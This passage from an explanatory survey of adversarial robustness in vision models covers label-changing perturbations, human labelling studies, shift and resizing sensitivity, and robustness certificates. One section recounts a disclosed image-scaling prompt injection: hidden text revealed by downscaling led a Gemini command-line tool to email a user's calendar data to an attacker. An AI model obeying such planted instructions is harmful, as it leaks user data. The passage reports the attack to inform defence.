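An example with two inputs, a and b, shows how this avoids the chain. Let τ be 2/3, and let the model answer "2" for a but not for b. The distribution around a assigns weight 3/4 to a and 1/4 to b. The answer "2" is robust at a because 3/4 exceeds 2/3, even though b is similar to a and gets a different answer. The distribution around b assigns weight 1/2 to each input, so b's answer is not robust, and the model still gives two different answers. Hornischer considers the approach promising but in need of more work.

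Allowing errors on rare neighbours is a serious weakness when dealing with adversarial examples, because an attacker looks for exactly those neighbours. The two small digit classifiers of Szegedy and colleagues would pass a test that weighted similar inputs by their probability under moderate random noise, although smaller changes chosen to fool them reduced their accuracy to zero.

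## Small changes that alter the right answer

The inherited-label argument assumes that no change within the budget alters the true label. Researchers have tested this by making such changes to handwritten digits and small photographs and asking people what they see. People sometimes see something different from what the original showed.

If the model's answer changes along with the true label, the model is right, but a robustness test counts an error. If the model keeps its old answer, the model is wrong, but the test counts a success. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, built inputs of this second kind, called invariance-based adversarial examples. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, define one as an altered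 version x′ of a correctly labelled original x such that

f(x′) = f(x), the true label of x′ differs from that of x, and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

People must also be able to label x′, so an unreadable scribble doesn't count. Without the budget, any 8 that the model classifies as a 3 would count as an altered 3.

A model can be almost perfectly accurate and still fail this way. Jacobsen and colleagues used points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. Their classifier decides which sphere a point is on by its distance from the centre, but ignores ten of the coordinates and still gets nearly 100% of test points right. An attacker can move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one by changing only the ignored coordinates, typically by about 0.7 in total, and the classifier's answer stays the same. Moving a point within the inner sphere never changes the answer, so a test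 that only checks for changed answers would find no fault there.

### Turning an 8 into a 3

Both papers used the MNIST digits, on which many researchers considered robustness nearly solved. To alter an 8, the program of Jacobsen and colleagues finds the closest training digit with a different label, say a 3, after trying small rotations, shifts, shears and changes of size. It groups the pixels where the two digits differ into clusters, copies different combinations of clusters from the 3 into the 8, and uses an image generator to score which result looks most like a real 3. On average, the altered digit differs from the original in about 26 of 784 pixels. A simpler version for ℓ∞ moves every pixel towards the other digit by at most 0.3.

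Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. Everyone agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits. Of the 100 digits altered in a few pixels, 48 got the same new label from at least 70% of the people who saw them, 34 kept the old label by the same standard, and 18 had no clear winner. Under ℓ∞, 14 got a new label and 74 kept the old one. If the most common answer decides, the label changed for 55 and 21 digits. (Tramèr and colleagues say that all 55 met the 70% standard, but together with the 34 and the 18 this would make 107 digits.)

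These numbers reflect the program's limitations more than what the ℓ∞ ball allows. At an ℓ∞ limit of 0.4, the program changed the label of 37% of digits, while one of the researchers, using an image editor that enforced the same limit, changed 88% by hand. Goodfellow and colleagues had found digits altered by up to 0.25 easy to read, but they had designed their changes to mislead a network, and nobody had looked for changes that would mislead a reader.

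Tramèr and colleagues then ran several models on the digits whose label had changed and counted how often each model gave the new label. Brackets mark changes that a defence was not designed to withstand.

| Model | Few changed pixels (ℓ0) | ℓ∞, 0.3 | ℓ∞, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Defence for ℓ0 | 38% | (19%) | (27%) |
| Binary-ABS, a defence that does well under both norms | 47% | 0% | 8% |
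| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ budget 0.3 | (56%) | 0% | (16%) |

The undefended model does best in every column, but its lead is uncertain. In the 2019 experiment, an undefended model agreed with people on only 54% of the ℓ0 digits and none of the ℓ∞ digits, no better than some defended models. A series of networks that Tramèr and colleagues trained at budgets from 0 to 0.4 gives more convincing evidence. Networks trained at larger budgets agreed with people less often on the altered digits.

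A model with certified robustness can still fail on these changes. One published model was proven to keep giving the correct original label for at least 87% of test digits under any ℓ∞ change up to 0.4. On the program's 100 digits at that budget, the model gave the original label 96% of the time, consistent with the proof, but people agreed with its answers only 63% of the time. On the 50 handmade digits, they agreed 12% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing.

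### Why training for a large budget makes this worse

A simple classifier discussed by Jacobsen and colleagues shows how a model can be too stable. Before classifying a digit, it sets every pixel above 0.5 to 1 (ink) and every other pixel to 0 (blank paper). MNIST pixels are nearly all close to 0 or 1, so a change of 0.4 can fade ink from 1 to 0.6 or darken paper from 0 to 0.4 without crossing 0.5. A person may see a faded 8 with a new 3 drawn over it, but the rounding restores the original 8, so the classifier's answer stays the same.

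Adversarial training at a budget of 0.4 rewards a network for ignoring any change of that size, including changes that turn one digit into another.

Such a network still does well on ordinary test digits because MNIST is tidier than handwriting in general. Tramèr and colleagues point out that the number of bright pixels is probably a poor clue to whether a digit is an 8, but within MNIST it is a fairly good one, and a change of 0.4 per pixel does not destroy it. They prove that this can happen in an artificial task. The true label is the sign of one feature, which equals +½ or −½, so a change of just over ½ can reverse it. In the cleaned-up data, a second feature, which equals +1 or −1, nearly always has the same sign. A model that uses only the second feature is almost always right on this data and withstands any change up to 0.99, well past the point where the true label can change.

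### Why no single radius is safe

Tramèr and colleagues argue that the problem extends beyond digits. Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change to an input x that gives it a different true label.

1. Let x be a 3, and let x₂ be the nearest picture of another digit, say a 5. It lies at distance ε*(x).
2. Suppose the norm is a poor measure of likeness, so that some x₁ is further from x than x₂ is, but is still a 3.
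3. If a model gives the same answer throughout a ball that includes x₂, it calls the 5 a 3.
4. If the ball is too small to include x₂, it is also too small to include x₁. Robustness within the ball then gives no assurance about x₁, and an attacker may find that the model gets it wrong.

The argument proves that robustness in a ball of fixed size cannot rule out both failures. It does not prove that every model must fail one way or the other, because the fourth step describes only what may happen. A model can be right about x₁ for reasons unrelated to the ball.

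A change that is small in an ℓp norm can easily alter the right answer for a photograph. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple using a change of ℓ2 size 19, while random noise of the same size was imperceptible. A norm without this problem would always place pictures of the same thing closer together than pictures of different things. Finding such a norm is as hard as solving the classification task, because anyone who had it could store one labelled picture per class and give each new picture the label of the nearest. An imperfect perceptual distance can still be better than an ℓp norm.

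### Attacked photographs at the standard budget

The digit examples use a large ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 or 0.4, and they might be peculiar to black-and-white pictures. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained a network to 73.71% robust accuracy, then a record, and examined the 2,629 test pictures on which AutoAttack had fooled it.

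Three members of the research team labelled the attacked pictures and said how confident they were, then did the same for the unaltered versions. GPT-4, an OpenAI model that accepts images, also labelled the attacked pictures. A picture counted as valid if two of the four labellers chose the original label, or if one person chose it with high confidence. This left 727 invalid pictures. In 39% of these, most of the human labellers chose the same wrong label as the network, often because the picture now clearly showed another animal or vehicle. The rest no longer showed anything clear.

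The three people got about 64% of the attacked pictures right on average. Assuming they would have got all 7,371 remaining test pictures right, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. A curve that Bartoldson and colleagues fitted to the results of their training runs also levels off near 90%, even for unlimited computing power and perfect training data.

So a model that labels pictures as people do could probably not score much above 90% on this benchmark. A model could score higher by wrongly giving the original label to pictures in which people see something else.

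The 90% figure is uncertain, partly because it comes from only three raters, who knew the purpose of the study. People's accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked pictures than on the unaltered versions, so their accuracy on the unaltered versions was between 85% and 89%, depending on whether the drop is relative or in percentage points. They would therefore have made roughly 300 to 400 of their 950 or so errors without any attack, because CIFAR-10 pictures are tiny and some are hard to read. AutoAttack would also produce different pictures against a different model. Nobody checked the attacked versions of the 7,371 pictures that the network got "right", although any invariance-based examples would be among them.

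On CIFAR-10, larger perturbation budgets allow changes that alter the correct label. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled human labellers, and other work in which changes of 32/255 turned images of one class into images of another. Some defences had aimed for robustness to changes of that size.

### Nudging a guess and changing what people see

Psychologists and computer scientists have also studied attacked pictures to test whether human vision has the same weaknesses as neural networks. Their results are evidence that the true label has changed only if people report seeing something different. People who have to choose between two answers may lean slightly towards the attacker's even when the picture still plainly shows the original object.

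Elsayed and colleagues showed 38 people pictures for about 65 milliseconds, followed by flashing random patterns, and had them choose between two labels such as "cat" and "dog". Some pictures had adversarial perturbations, which changed pixel values by up to 32 on a scale of 255 and fooled ten networks whose input had been blurred to imitate the eye. As a control, other pictures had the same perturbation turned upside down. Of the 35 people who judged cats and dogs, 22 were less accurate with the real perturbation than with the upside-down one. When neither label was correct, as when they had to call an aeroplane a cat or a dog, people picked the label the attacker had chosen more than half the time. With unlimited time, people generally still saw the original class, so the true label had not changed.

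Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit and reduced the changes to between 2 and 16 brightness steps. In one experiment, 389 people saw two versions of the same photograph, such as an omelette, one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". In some blocks of questions they chose the version that looked more like a cat, and in others the one that looked more like a truck. At 2 steps, people chose the version the attacker intended 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A neural network that the attacker had not used to make the pictures did so 85.3% of the time. When people only had to say what a single picture showed, they made few errors even at 16 steps.

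Forced-choice experiments need careful controls. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) found that people could often predict which label a network would give to a picture designed to fool it. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) controlled for the choice of pictures and answer options, and agreement between people and networks fell to near chance. Veerabadran and colleagues avoid much of this problem by comparing two versions of one photograph and changing the question, and their effect, though tiny, seems real. It does not threaten the premise that small changes preserve the right answer, because the altered photograph of an omelette still shows an omelette.

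Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found that small perturbations can change which category people see in a picture. They showed 119 online participants each picture for 200 milliseconds, with no masking pattern afterwards, and asked them to choose from nine animal categories. The perturbations had an ℓ2 size of up to 30 in pictures of 224 by 224 pixels. Random changes of that size leave people's answers stable, and perturbations computed from an ordinary network also had little effect. But when the researchers computed them from an adversarially trained network, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original category. In a second experiment they chose a new category in advance, and people picked it about 60% of the time, against 11% by chance. Varying the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference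 to how often people's answers departed from the original category.

An ℓ2 size of 30 is about a quarter of the typical distance between two ImageNet pictures, which Gaziv and colleagues put at 130. Spread evenly, it changes each colour value by about 20 of 255 steps. The usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 allows an ℓ2 size of at most about 6, so these pictures are far outside it. They show that the true label can change well within the range where random noise is harmless, but not that the usual budget is unsafe.

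The difference between the two kinds of network probably also explains the CIFAR-10 result. An ordinary network can be fooled by patterns that mean little to people, so an attacker doesn't need to make the image look like a different object. Adversarial training stops many of these patterns from working, and the changes that still fool the network are more likely to be ones that people would notice and interpret as the network does. If so, the assumption that small changes preserve the right answer becomes less reliable as models become more robust.

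Even perturbations that look like noise contain some features that people recognize. Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, averaged 2,700 perturbations of each photograph, computed from 270 networks. People shown only the averaged perturbation picked the photograph's class from a list of 20 with 80.7% accuracy. Much of the averaged pattern was a faint negative of the object, so adding it to the photograph lowers the object's contrast.

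McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes in Robustified, but Not Standard*, extended this work to networks fitted to brain scans. Perturbations from adversarially trained networks transferred to other adversarially trained networks and changed the pictures in meaningful ways. The researchers tested how the perturbations affected predicted brain responses and left tests on people to future experiments.

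### One word in a text

Changing one word or even one letter of a text can reverse its meaning. "The mushrooms are safe to eat" and "The mushrooms are not safe to eat" differ by one word, and "The bridge is now open" and "The bridge is not open" differ by one letter. Yet replacing four or five words with synonyms may leave the meaning unchanged. If the size of a change is measured by the number of edits, a model that gives the same answer after any one-word change has to ignore "not".

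Tramèr and colleagues mention a 2019 study in which Kaushik and others asked people to change the meaning of a document with as few edits as possible. This is the same task as redrawing a digit by hand, and it produces pairs of texts for which a good model should give different answers.

### What a smaller budget costs

Smaller budgets can avoid this problem for pictures, though they have a drawback. If ε is smaller than ε*(x) for every original x in the test, every inherited label is correct and the premise holds. This doesn't work for text, because even the smallest edit, one letter, can change the right answer. A tester has to limit the permitted edits by their meaning instead.

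If every picture in a data set gets the same radius, that radius must be small enough for the picture whose true label changes most easily. For a tomato on the border between ripe and unripe, the safe radius is almost zero. Jacobsen and colleagues found some pairs of digits much easier to turn into each other than other pairs, and doubted that one radius would suit a whole data set. A tester could give each picture its own radius, but would then have to know where its true label changes. Testers assume that a changed picture keeps its original label so that they don't have to find this out.

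A smaller ball also excludes more of the changes that a model should withstand, such as the picture x₁ in the trade-off argument. An attacker can still make those changes.

Training with a small budget can also have side effects on larger changes. In experiments by Tramèr and colleagues, networks trained with budgets below 0.1 agreed with people less often than an undefended network did on digits altered by much more than those budgets. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training reduced the problem, but at large budgets these networks still did worse than an undefended one.

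Bartoldson and colleagues propose keeping the perturbation budget and dropping from the test any picture that AutoAttack can make invalid. Without those 727 pictures, their network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people rises to 96.46%. But the pictures were chosen using attacks on a single network, so testing a more robust model would require new human labelling.

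## Resizing, cropping and shifting an image

A small limit on pixel changes excludes some of the most common changes to pictures. Phones shrink photographs before sending them, websites crop them to fit a frame, and a camera that turns by a fraction of a degree shifts the whole scene by a pixel. Such changes are usually content-preserving, meaning that the picture still shows the same thing, however much its pixel values differ.

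### The distance of a one-pixel shift

Suppose a 32 by 32 greyscale image has vertical stripes one pixel wide, alternately black (0) and white (1). A one-pixel wraparound shift to the right, which moves the rightmost column to the left edge, turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black. The perturbation has an ℓ∞ norm of 1 and an ℓ2 norm of √1,024 = 32, compared with the usual budgets of 8/255 and 0.5. These are the largest possible distances between two greyscale images of this size, yet both images show the same stripes. A second one-pixel shift restores the original exactly, so the distance falls to zero.

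The same shift produces very different distances in other pictures:

| Picture, shifted by one pixel | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flat grey | 0 | 0 |
| Even ramp from black on the left to white on the right (ignoring the edge column) | 0.032 | 1.0 |
| Left half black, right half white | 1 | 8 |
| One-pixel stripes | 1 | 32 |

Even for the ramp, which goes from black to white as gradually as 32 columns allow, the change slightly exceeds the ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 and has twice the permitted ℓ2 size. The distance depends mostly on how much sharp detail the picture contains.

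However, all four changes are as small as a whole-pixel shift can be when measured in pixels of movement. So the minimal-change assumption can still hold if the tester measures each kind of change in its own unit, such as pixels for shifts and degrees for rotations, but each kind then needs its own limit.

The pixel-by-pixel difference between two images of different sizes is undefined, because their pixels don't pair up. Comparing them requires resizing at least one, and the distance depends on the method. For example, a row of four pixels, (0, 1, 0, 1), can be halved to compare it with a row of two, (0.5, 0.5). Averaging each pair of neighbours gives (0.5, 0.5), at distance zero from the shorter row. Keeping only the first pixel of each pair, a form of nearest-neighbour resizing, gives (0, 0), at an ℓ∞ distance of 0.5 and an ℓ2 distance of 0.71. The size chosen for the comparison can also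 change the distance. Doubling the width and height of two equally sized images by repeating every pixel leaves their ℓ∞ distance unchanged, doubles their ℓ2 distance and quadruples their ℓ0 distance.

A crop both moves the picture and changes its size. Suppose a photograph shows a cat on a sofa. One crop trims some wallpaper, another keeps only the cat, and a third keeps the sofa but removes the cat. Only the third changes the true label, though losing the sofa in the second may confuse a model that has learned to expect cats on sofas. After the crops are enlarged to the original format, all three can lie at similar, very large distances from the original, so no pixel budget would admit the first two and exclude the third. A tester has to know where the cat is to know whether the label still applies. An attacker may also crop on purpose, as pirates do with films.

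### Searching through rotations and shifts

*Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) replaces the limit on pixel changes with limits on rotation and shifting. The attacker may rotate an image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to about 10% of its size in each direction, which is 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 pixels for ImageNet. Black pixels fill the gaps left by the movement.

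Each such change consists of one angle and two shifts, so the attacker can try every combination on a grid. With 31 angles and 5 shifts along each axis, this takes 775 attempts per picture. The table gives accuracy on unaltered pictures, under one random change, under the worst change on the grid, and under the worst shift without rotation.

| Data and training | Unaltered | Random | Worst | Worst shift only |
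|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 99.3% | 94.2% | 26.0% | 89.8% |
| MNIST, adversarial (ℓ∞) | 98.7% | 88.0% | 1.2% | 34.1% |
| MNIST, worst of ten | 99.5% | 99.4% | 97.3% | 99.0% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% | 66.2% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial (ℓ∞) | 80.2% | 58.3% | 6.0% | 59.0% |
| CIFAR-10, worst of ten | 91.3% | 92.4% | 69.2% | 83.0% |
| ImageNet, standard | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% | 60.4% |
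| ImageNet, worst of ten | 76.1% | 73.2% | 52.8% | 61.2% |

Adversarial training on pixel perturbations gave little or no protection. On MNIST it made the network far more vulnerable. A shift of at most 3 pixels cut its accuracy to 34.1%, compared with 89.8% for the ordinary network. Engstrom and colleagues also combined pixel perturbations with rotations and shifts, and found that the total loss in accuracy was roughly the sum of the separate losses.

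Rotating and shifting a picture can push part of it out of the frame, so some of these errors might have been due to missing content. To test this, the researchers put the pictures on a larger black canvas, so that nothing was cut off, and retrained the networks. Worst-case accuracy was still only 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet.

Gradient-based attacks, the standard way to search for small pixel changes, worked badly for rotations and shifts. On CIFAR-10, 200 steps of projected gradient descent left the standard network with 62.7% accuracy, while trying ten random rotations and shifts per picture left it with 20.1%. A tester who used only the gradient-based attack would have rated the network as fairly robust. When Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift, they found many low peaks where a gradient search gets stuck.

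Worst-of-ten training, the most effective defence in the table, applies ten random rotations and shifts to each training picture and trains the network on the version with the highest loss. Adding a vote among the network's answers for several randomly rotated and shifted copies of each input raised worst-case accuracy to 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet. The ImageNet network still loses about a quarter of its accuracy to rotations and shifts that wouldn't trouble a person.

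### Errors that nobody searched for

Engstrom and colleagues still had an attacker choosing the worst movement. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, fixed the change in advance and measured how often it altered the network's answer. They gave six networks 1,000 ImageNet pictures each and used four one-pixel changes:

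- They cut a random square out of the photograph, resized it to 224 by 224 pixels, and then moved the square by one pixel diagonally.
- They shrank the photograph to about 100 pixels, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel.
- They did the same with a background filled in from the colours of the photograph.
- They left the small photograph in place and enlarged it by one pixel, for instance from 100 to 101.

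People can't see the difference between the two versions of a picture. When the crop moved, one published copy of ResNet50, a common network, changed its answer for 6% of pictures, and another did so for 14%. When the photograph moved on a black background, the rates were 20% and 29%. If the network gives the same object two different labels, at least one must be wrong, though it may be the first.

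These failures are surprising because engineers designed convolutional networks to cope with shifts. They apply the same small filters at every position, so when the picture moves, the pattern of responses moves with it. If the network adds up each filter's responses over the whole picture, the total shouldn't depend on position. The failures occur because most networks, to save computation, keep only every second response in several of their layers.

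Suppose a filter produces a row of seven responses, (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0), and the network keeps only the first, third, fifth and seventh. The kept values total 0. If the picture moves one pixel to the left, the 1 moves to the third position and the total becomes 1. Under the sampling theorem of signal processing, samples represent a signal faithfully only if the sampling frequency is at least twice the highest frequency in the signal. The total changes because the responses are sampled too sparsely, which causes a distortion called aliasing. One of the networks that Azulay and Weiss tested reduces resolution by a total factor of 60 in each direction, so it is exactly stable for only one in 3,600 shifts.

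Blurring before discarding values should help. With blurring weights of 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1, the two rows become (0, 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0) and (1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0, 0). Keeping every second value gives (0, 4, 4, 0) and (1, 6, 1, 0), which both add up to 8. But neural networks also contain nonlinear steps. If one of these steps next discards every value below 5, the totals become 0 and 6, and the network can again distinguish the two positions.

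Azulay and Weiss tested networks with this kind of blur, which Zhang had proposed in 2019. Shifting a photograph by one pixel on a black background still changed about 15% of the networks' answers when the photograph's size differed from the sizes used in training. Small networks that discard no responses were completely stable under shifts on CIFAR-10, but this approach requires too much computation to be practical for large pictures.

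Training on randomly shifted crops, a routine practice, doesn't solve the problem either. Azulay and Weiss found that it makes models stable mainly on pictures that resemble the training pictures. Photographers tend to frame a given subject in similar ways. Nearly all the Tibetan terriers in ImageNet, for example, are centred close-ups of the face. The chance that a one-pixel shift changed the model's answer was close to zero for typical pictures but approached 30% for the least typical. Test sets gathered in the same way as the training data will therefore understate the problem.

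### Wraparound shifts and camera shifts

Later designs come close to removing the sensitivity to wraparound shifts. *Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) modifies the vision transformer, a network that cuts a picture into square patches and combines information across them in a step called attention. A one-pixel shift changes the content of every patch. The paper replaces or filters each operation that causes aliasing, and uses a form of attention for which it proves that a shifted input gives a correspondingly shifted output. Under the worst whole-pixel shift, a standard transformer's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 82.0% to 70.9%, while the redesigned version's fell from 81.8% to 81.3%. The redesigned version was nearly as stable under half-pixel shifts, which an earlier remedy designed for whole pixels handled less well, but it needs more computation.

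When a real camera turns slightly, however, new scenery enters on one side of the frame, rather than the column of pixels lost from the other side. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) imitated this by cutting overlapping 224-by-224-pixel windows from a slightly larger picture, using only pictures whose labelled object stays fully in view. They tested OpenCLIP and DINOv2, general-purpose image models trained on very large datasets, and a convolutional network that Michaeli and colleagues had built to be exactly stable under wraparound shifts.

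Stability was measured both by whether the label stayed the same and by whether the model's internal description of the picture kept the same nearest neighbour among 1,300 pictures of the same class. An attacker chose the worst shift within the limit.

| Model | Accuracy | Label unchanged, 1 pixel | Label unchanged, 9 pixels | Neighbour unchanged, 1 pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | 69.3% | 85.4% | 65.3% | 57.0% |
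| DINOv2 | 84.1% | 93.5% | 84.2% | 62.4% |
| Network built for wraparound shifts | 74.9% | 97.3% | 87.7% | 89.8% |

Shifman and Weiss emphasise that a one-pixel shift changes the best models' description of about 40% of pictures. That figure comes from the neighbour test, which is very strict because many pictures of the same class are nearly equally close. The same shift changes DINOv2's label for 6.5% of pictures, which is a much smaller problem but still striking for a shift that nobody can see. Stability under wraparound shifts only partly carries over to camera shifts.

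### Vision-language models

*Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya, 2025) tested whether vision-language models, which can answer written questions about pictures, give the same answer after small changes. In one example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model from Alibaba, correctly answered yes when asked whether a picture contained two monarch butterflies. After a two-pixel wraparound shift, it answered no. Its stated probability had changed a lot, so the original answer hadn't been a near tie.

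On a benchmark of simple questions about photographs, at least one horizontal shift of up to 16 pixels changed Qwen's answer for 17% of the pictures. On a sample of 560 pictures, the figures were 19% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 17% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Any particular shift changed only 6% to 8% of answers. Shrinking the picture to 90% of its size changed 8% of answers for Qwen and GPT-4o and 6% for Gemini. Answers that stayed the same under all the changes were more likely to be right.

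In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested nine open models on 869 multiple-choice questions that depend heavily on the picture. Of the many kinds of alteration they tried, the most harmful everyday ones were geometric. Each model's worst alteration lowered its accuracy by 26 to 34 percentage points, and strong resampling and elastic warping caused the largest drops. Strong resampling removed about two thirds of the accuracy that models gained from having the picture. At such settings a picture may lose details that the question asks about, so part of the loss could be unavoidable.

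The same caution applies to flipped images. Flipping a picture left to right lowered scores by an average of 6.9 points, and turning it upside down lowered them by 10.3. Saxena and colleagues call these transformations trivial, but a mirror image changes the right answer to "Is the ball on the left blue?" and makes writing hard to read. Flipping doesn't change what an object is called, so the original label is more reliable for object names than for questions about the image.

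In *Can't Find Waldo*, Schild and de Melo (2026) chose changes that avoid most of this ambiguity. They enlarged pictures smoothly by factors of 1.5 to 6, or placed them on a larger white canvas. The canvas leaves every original pixel value intact, but the pixel distance between the padded picture and the original is undefined because their sizes differ. They tested ten open models on 1,000 questions and measured the share of originally correct answers that stayed correct, averaged over the sizes.

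A model that is stable under one harmless geometric change isn't necessarily stable under another. Mistral's Pixtral-12B kept 89% of its correct answers when the images were enlarged, but only 52% when white space was added to extend them in one direction. Qwen3-VL-8B kept 68% when the images were enlarged and 84% when white space was added.

Schild and de Melo propose several causes. Models can usually take in only a limited number of patches, so the system shrinks very large pictures first, which removes fine detail. Shifting the patch boundaries can split an important detail in two. Unusually long or tall images also produce position codes that were rare in training. This last cause is the best supported, because padding in one direction did more harm than padding in both, even though one-directional padding creates fewer patches.

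They also whited out everything irrelevant to the question, which removes the context without moving the relevant part. All the models they tested did better, so removing context can help with specific questions about a large scene.

Their conclusion that only a small fraction of errors come from poor reasoning is less convincing. Changing the format corrected 30% to 49% of the originally wrong answers. Llama-3.2-11B was wrong about half the time, but it got only 11.4% of all questions wrong in every version. Some of these corrections were probably lucky guesses, because any change to a wrong yes-or-no answer corrects it, and a model that guessed among four options would get at least one of ten versions right 94% of the time.

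None of these studies included the leading closed models of 2026. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash are now old, and the open models are comparatively small, so the exact rates may not apply to the strongest systems.

### Resizing as a way in for attackers

The software around a model often shrinks a picture before the model processes it. An attacker can exploit this step without knowing anything about the model itself. Suppose the software reduces a square picture from 1,120 to 224 pixels a side by nearest-neighbour resizing. It divides the picture into blocks of 5 by 5 pixels, keeps one pixel from each block and discards the other 24. The model receives 50,176 of the 1,254,400 pixels, or 4%. An attacker who controls those pixels controls the model's entire input, while a person looking at the full picture mostly sees the other 96%.

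Whether this counts as a small change depends on where one measures it. In the uploaded file, the attacker has altered only 4% of the pixels, but some of them by the full range from 0 to 1, far more than the usual ℓ∞ budgets allow. In the reduced copy, every pixel may be different. The true label also depends on the version, since people might call the upload a cat and the reduced copy a dog. A model that answers "dog" has correctly classified the picture it received, so the fault lies in the resizing, and making the model more robust wouldn't help.

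Xiao and colleagues described such image-scaling attacks in 2019. In 2020, Quiring and colleagues traced them to resizing methods that give most pixels little or no weight, and recommended methods that use every pixel. If the software averages all 25 pixels in a block, fully changing one of them moves the average by at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker would then have to alter most of the upload to plant an arbitrary picture in the reduced copy, and people would notice.

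The attack has since become more serious, because some models now follow instructions written in pictures. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), a disclosure by the security company Trail of Bits, describes pictures that look harmless at full size but reveal written commands when software shrinks them. The company demonstrated this on several Google products, including the Gemini command-line tool and Google Assistant, and on the AI service Genspark. In one demonstration, a user gave such a picture to the Gemini tool, which was set to use other services without asking for confirmation, and the tool e-mailed the user's calendar data to the attacker.

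Trail of Bits disagrees with the search for a safe resizing method, partly because software libraries implement the same named method differently and the attacks aren't limited to a few methods. The company recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them. Where shrinking is necessary, it says users should see a preview of what the model will receive. Most important, text in a picture shouldn't be able to trigger a sensitive action without the user's confirmation. Requiring confirmation seems the soundest measure, because it still works if an attacker finds another way to hide the text. Careful averaging is still worthwhile for ordinary classifiers, which have no user to ask.

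### Cropping as a defence

Cropping and resizing an image might also spoil an adversarial perturbation, which depends on precise alignment between each pixel change and the network's weights. In 2017, Guo and colleagues proposed taking random crops of each image, rescaling them and averaging the model's predictions.

This works against an attacker who prepares the perturbation for the uncropped picture. But an attacker who knows about the defence can look for a perturbation that works on average over many random crops. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke the defence this way in 2018, and the perturbation could stay small. Random cropping had made the attacker's search harder but had not removed the errors close to the original picture.

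Shifman and Weiss use cropping only to stop camera shifts from changing the model's answer. Their method scores every possible crop of the picture and passes only the highest-scoring one to the model. It has to pick the same crop after the picture moves, but that crop needn't be well centred on the object, so even a score based on a fixed random filter will do. With a slightly more sensible filter, the share of pictures whose label didn't change under the worst one-pixel shift rose from 93.5% to 98.8% for DINOv2, while accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.4%. The method requires no retraining, but it doesn't protect against pixel perturbations, because an attacker can work out which crop the model will receive and perturb that.

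### Certificates for movement

A certificate for pixel perturbations guarantees little when the image moves. Shifting the half-black, half-white picture by one pixel changes it by an ℓ2 distance of 8, well outside the certified ℓ2 radius of 1.16 from the earlier smoothing example.

Robustness to wraparound shifts by whole pixels is easy to prove, because a 32 by 32 pixel image has only 1,024 possible positions and a computer can test them all. Rotations can't all be tested, because there are infinitely many angles. Engstrom and colleagues tested a grid of 775 points, which can reveal errors but can't rule them out. They found that the angles that fool a network often lie in scattered, separate ranges.

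Randomized smoothing can also protect against shifts if the program moves the picture by random distances, with standard deviation σ, instead of adding noise to the pixel values. The earlier proof still applies when shifts wrap around and lose no detail, because two such shifts are equivalent to a single shift. With σ = 4 pixels and at least 99% of the shifted copies classified as "cat", the answer stays "cat" for shifts of up to 4 × 2.326 ≈ 9.3 pixels.

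Rotation and scaling are harder because each step requires estimating new pixel values between the old ones. Rotating a picture by 10 degrees and then by 20 gives slightly different pixels from rotating it by 30 degrees at once. A valid proof of robustness must bound this difference. Fischer and colleagues studied this problem in 2020.

Camera shifts raise another difficulty, since they bring in scenery that the original picture doesn't contain. No calculation on the original alone can cover every such shift. The crop-selection method of Shifman and Weiss comes with a guarantee about averages instead. Suppose 85 crop positions fit along each side of the picture, as they do for crops of 140 pixels in a picture of 224. If the camera may shift by one pixel in any direction, all the shifted versions together contain 87 × 87 crops, of which 83 × 83 appear in every version. When the best-scoring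 crop is one of those shared by all, every version leads to the same crop and the same answer. If the best score is equally likely to fall anywhere, the probability of this is

(83/87)² ≈ 91.0%

For shifts of up to nine pixels it is (67/103)² ≈ 42.3%. Both values match the bounds that Shifman and Weiss report. Measured label stability is higher, at 98.8% and 89.5% for DINOv2, because different crops of the same object often get the same label.

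## Changes of lighting, weather and camera

When a cloud covers the sun, every pixel of a photograph changes, but the objects in it stay where they are. Shifting an image by one pixel usually exceeds a pixel budget, while a slight change of lighting can stay within one. Whether a change stays within the budget depends on the norm, the resolution and the kind of change.

### Which lighting changes fit inside the ball

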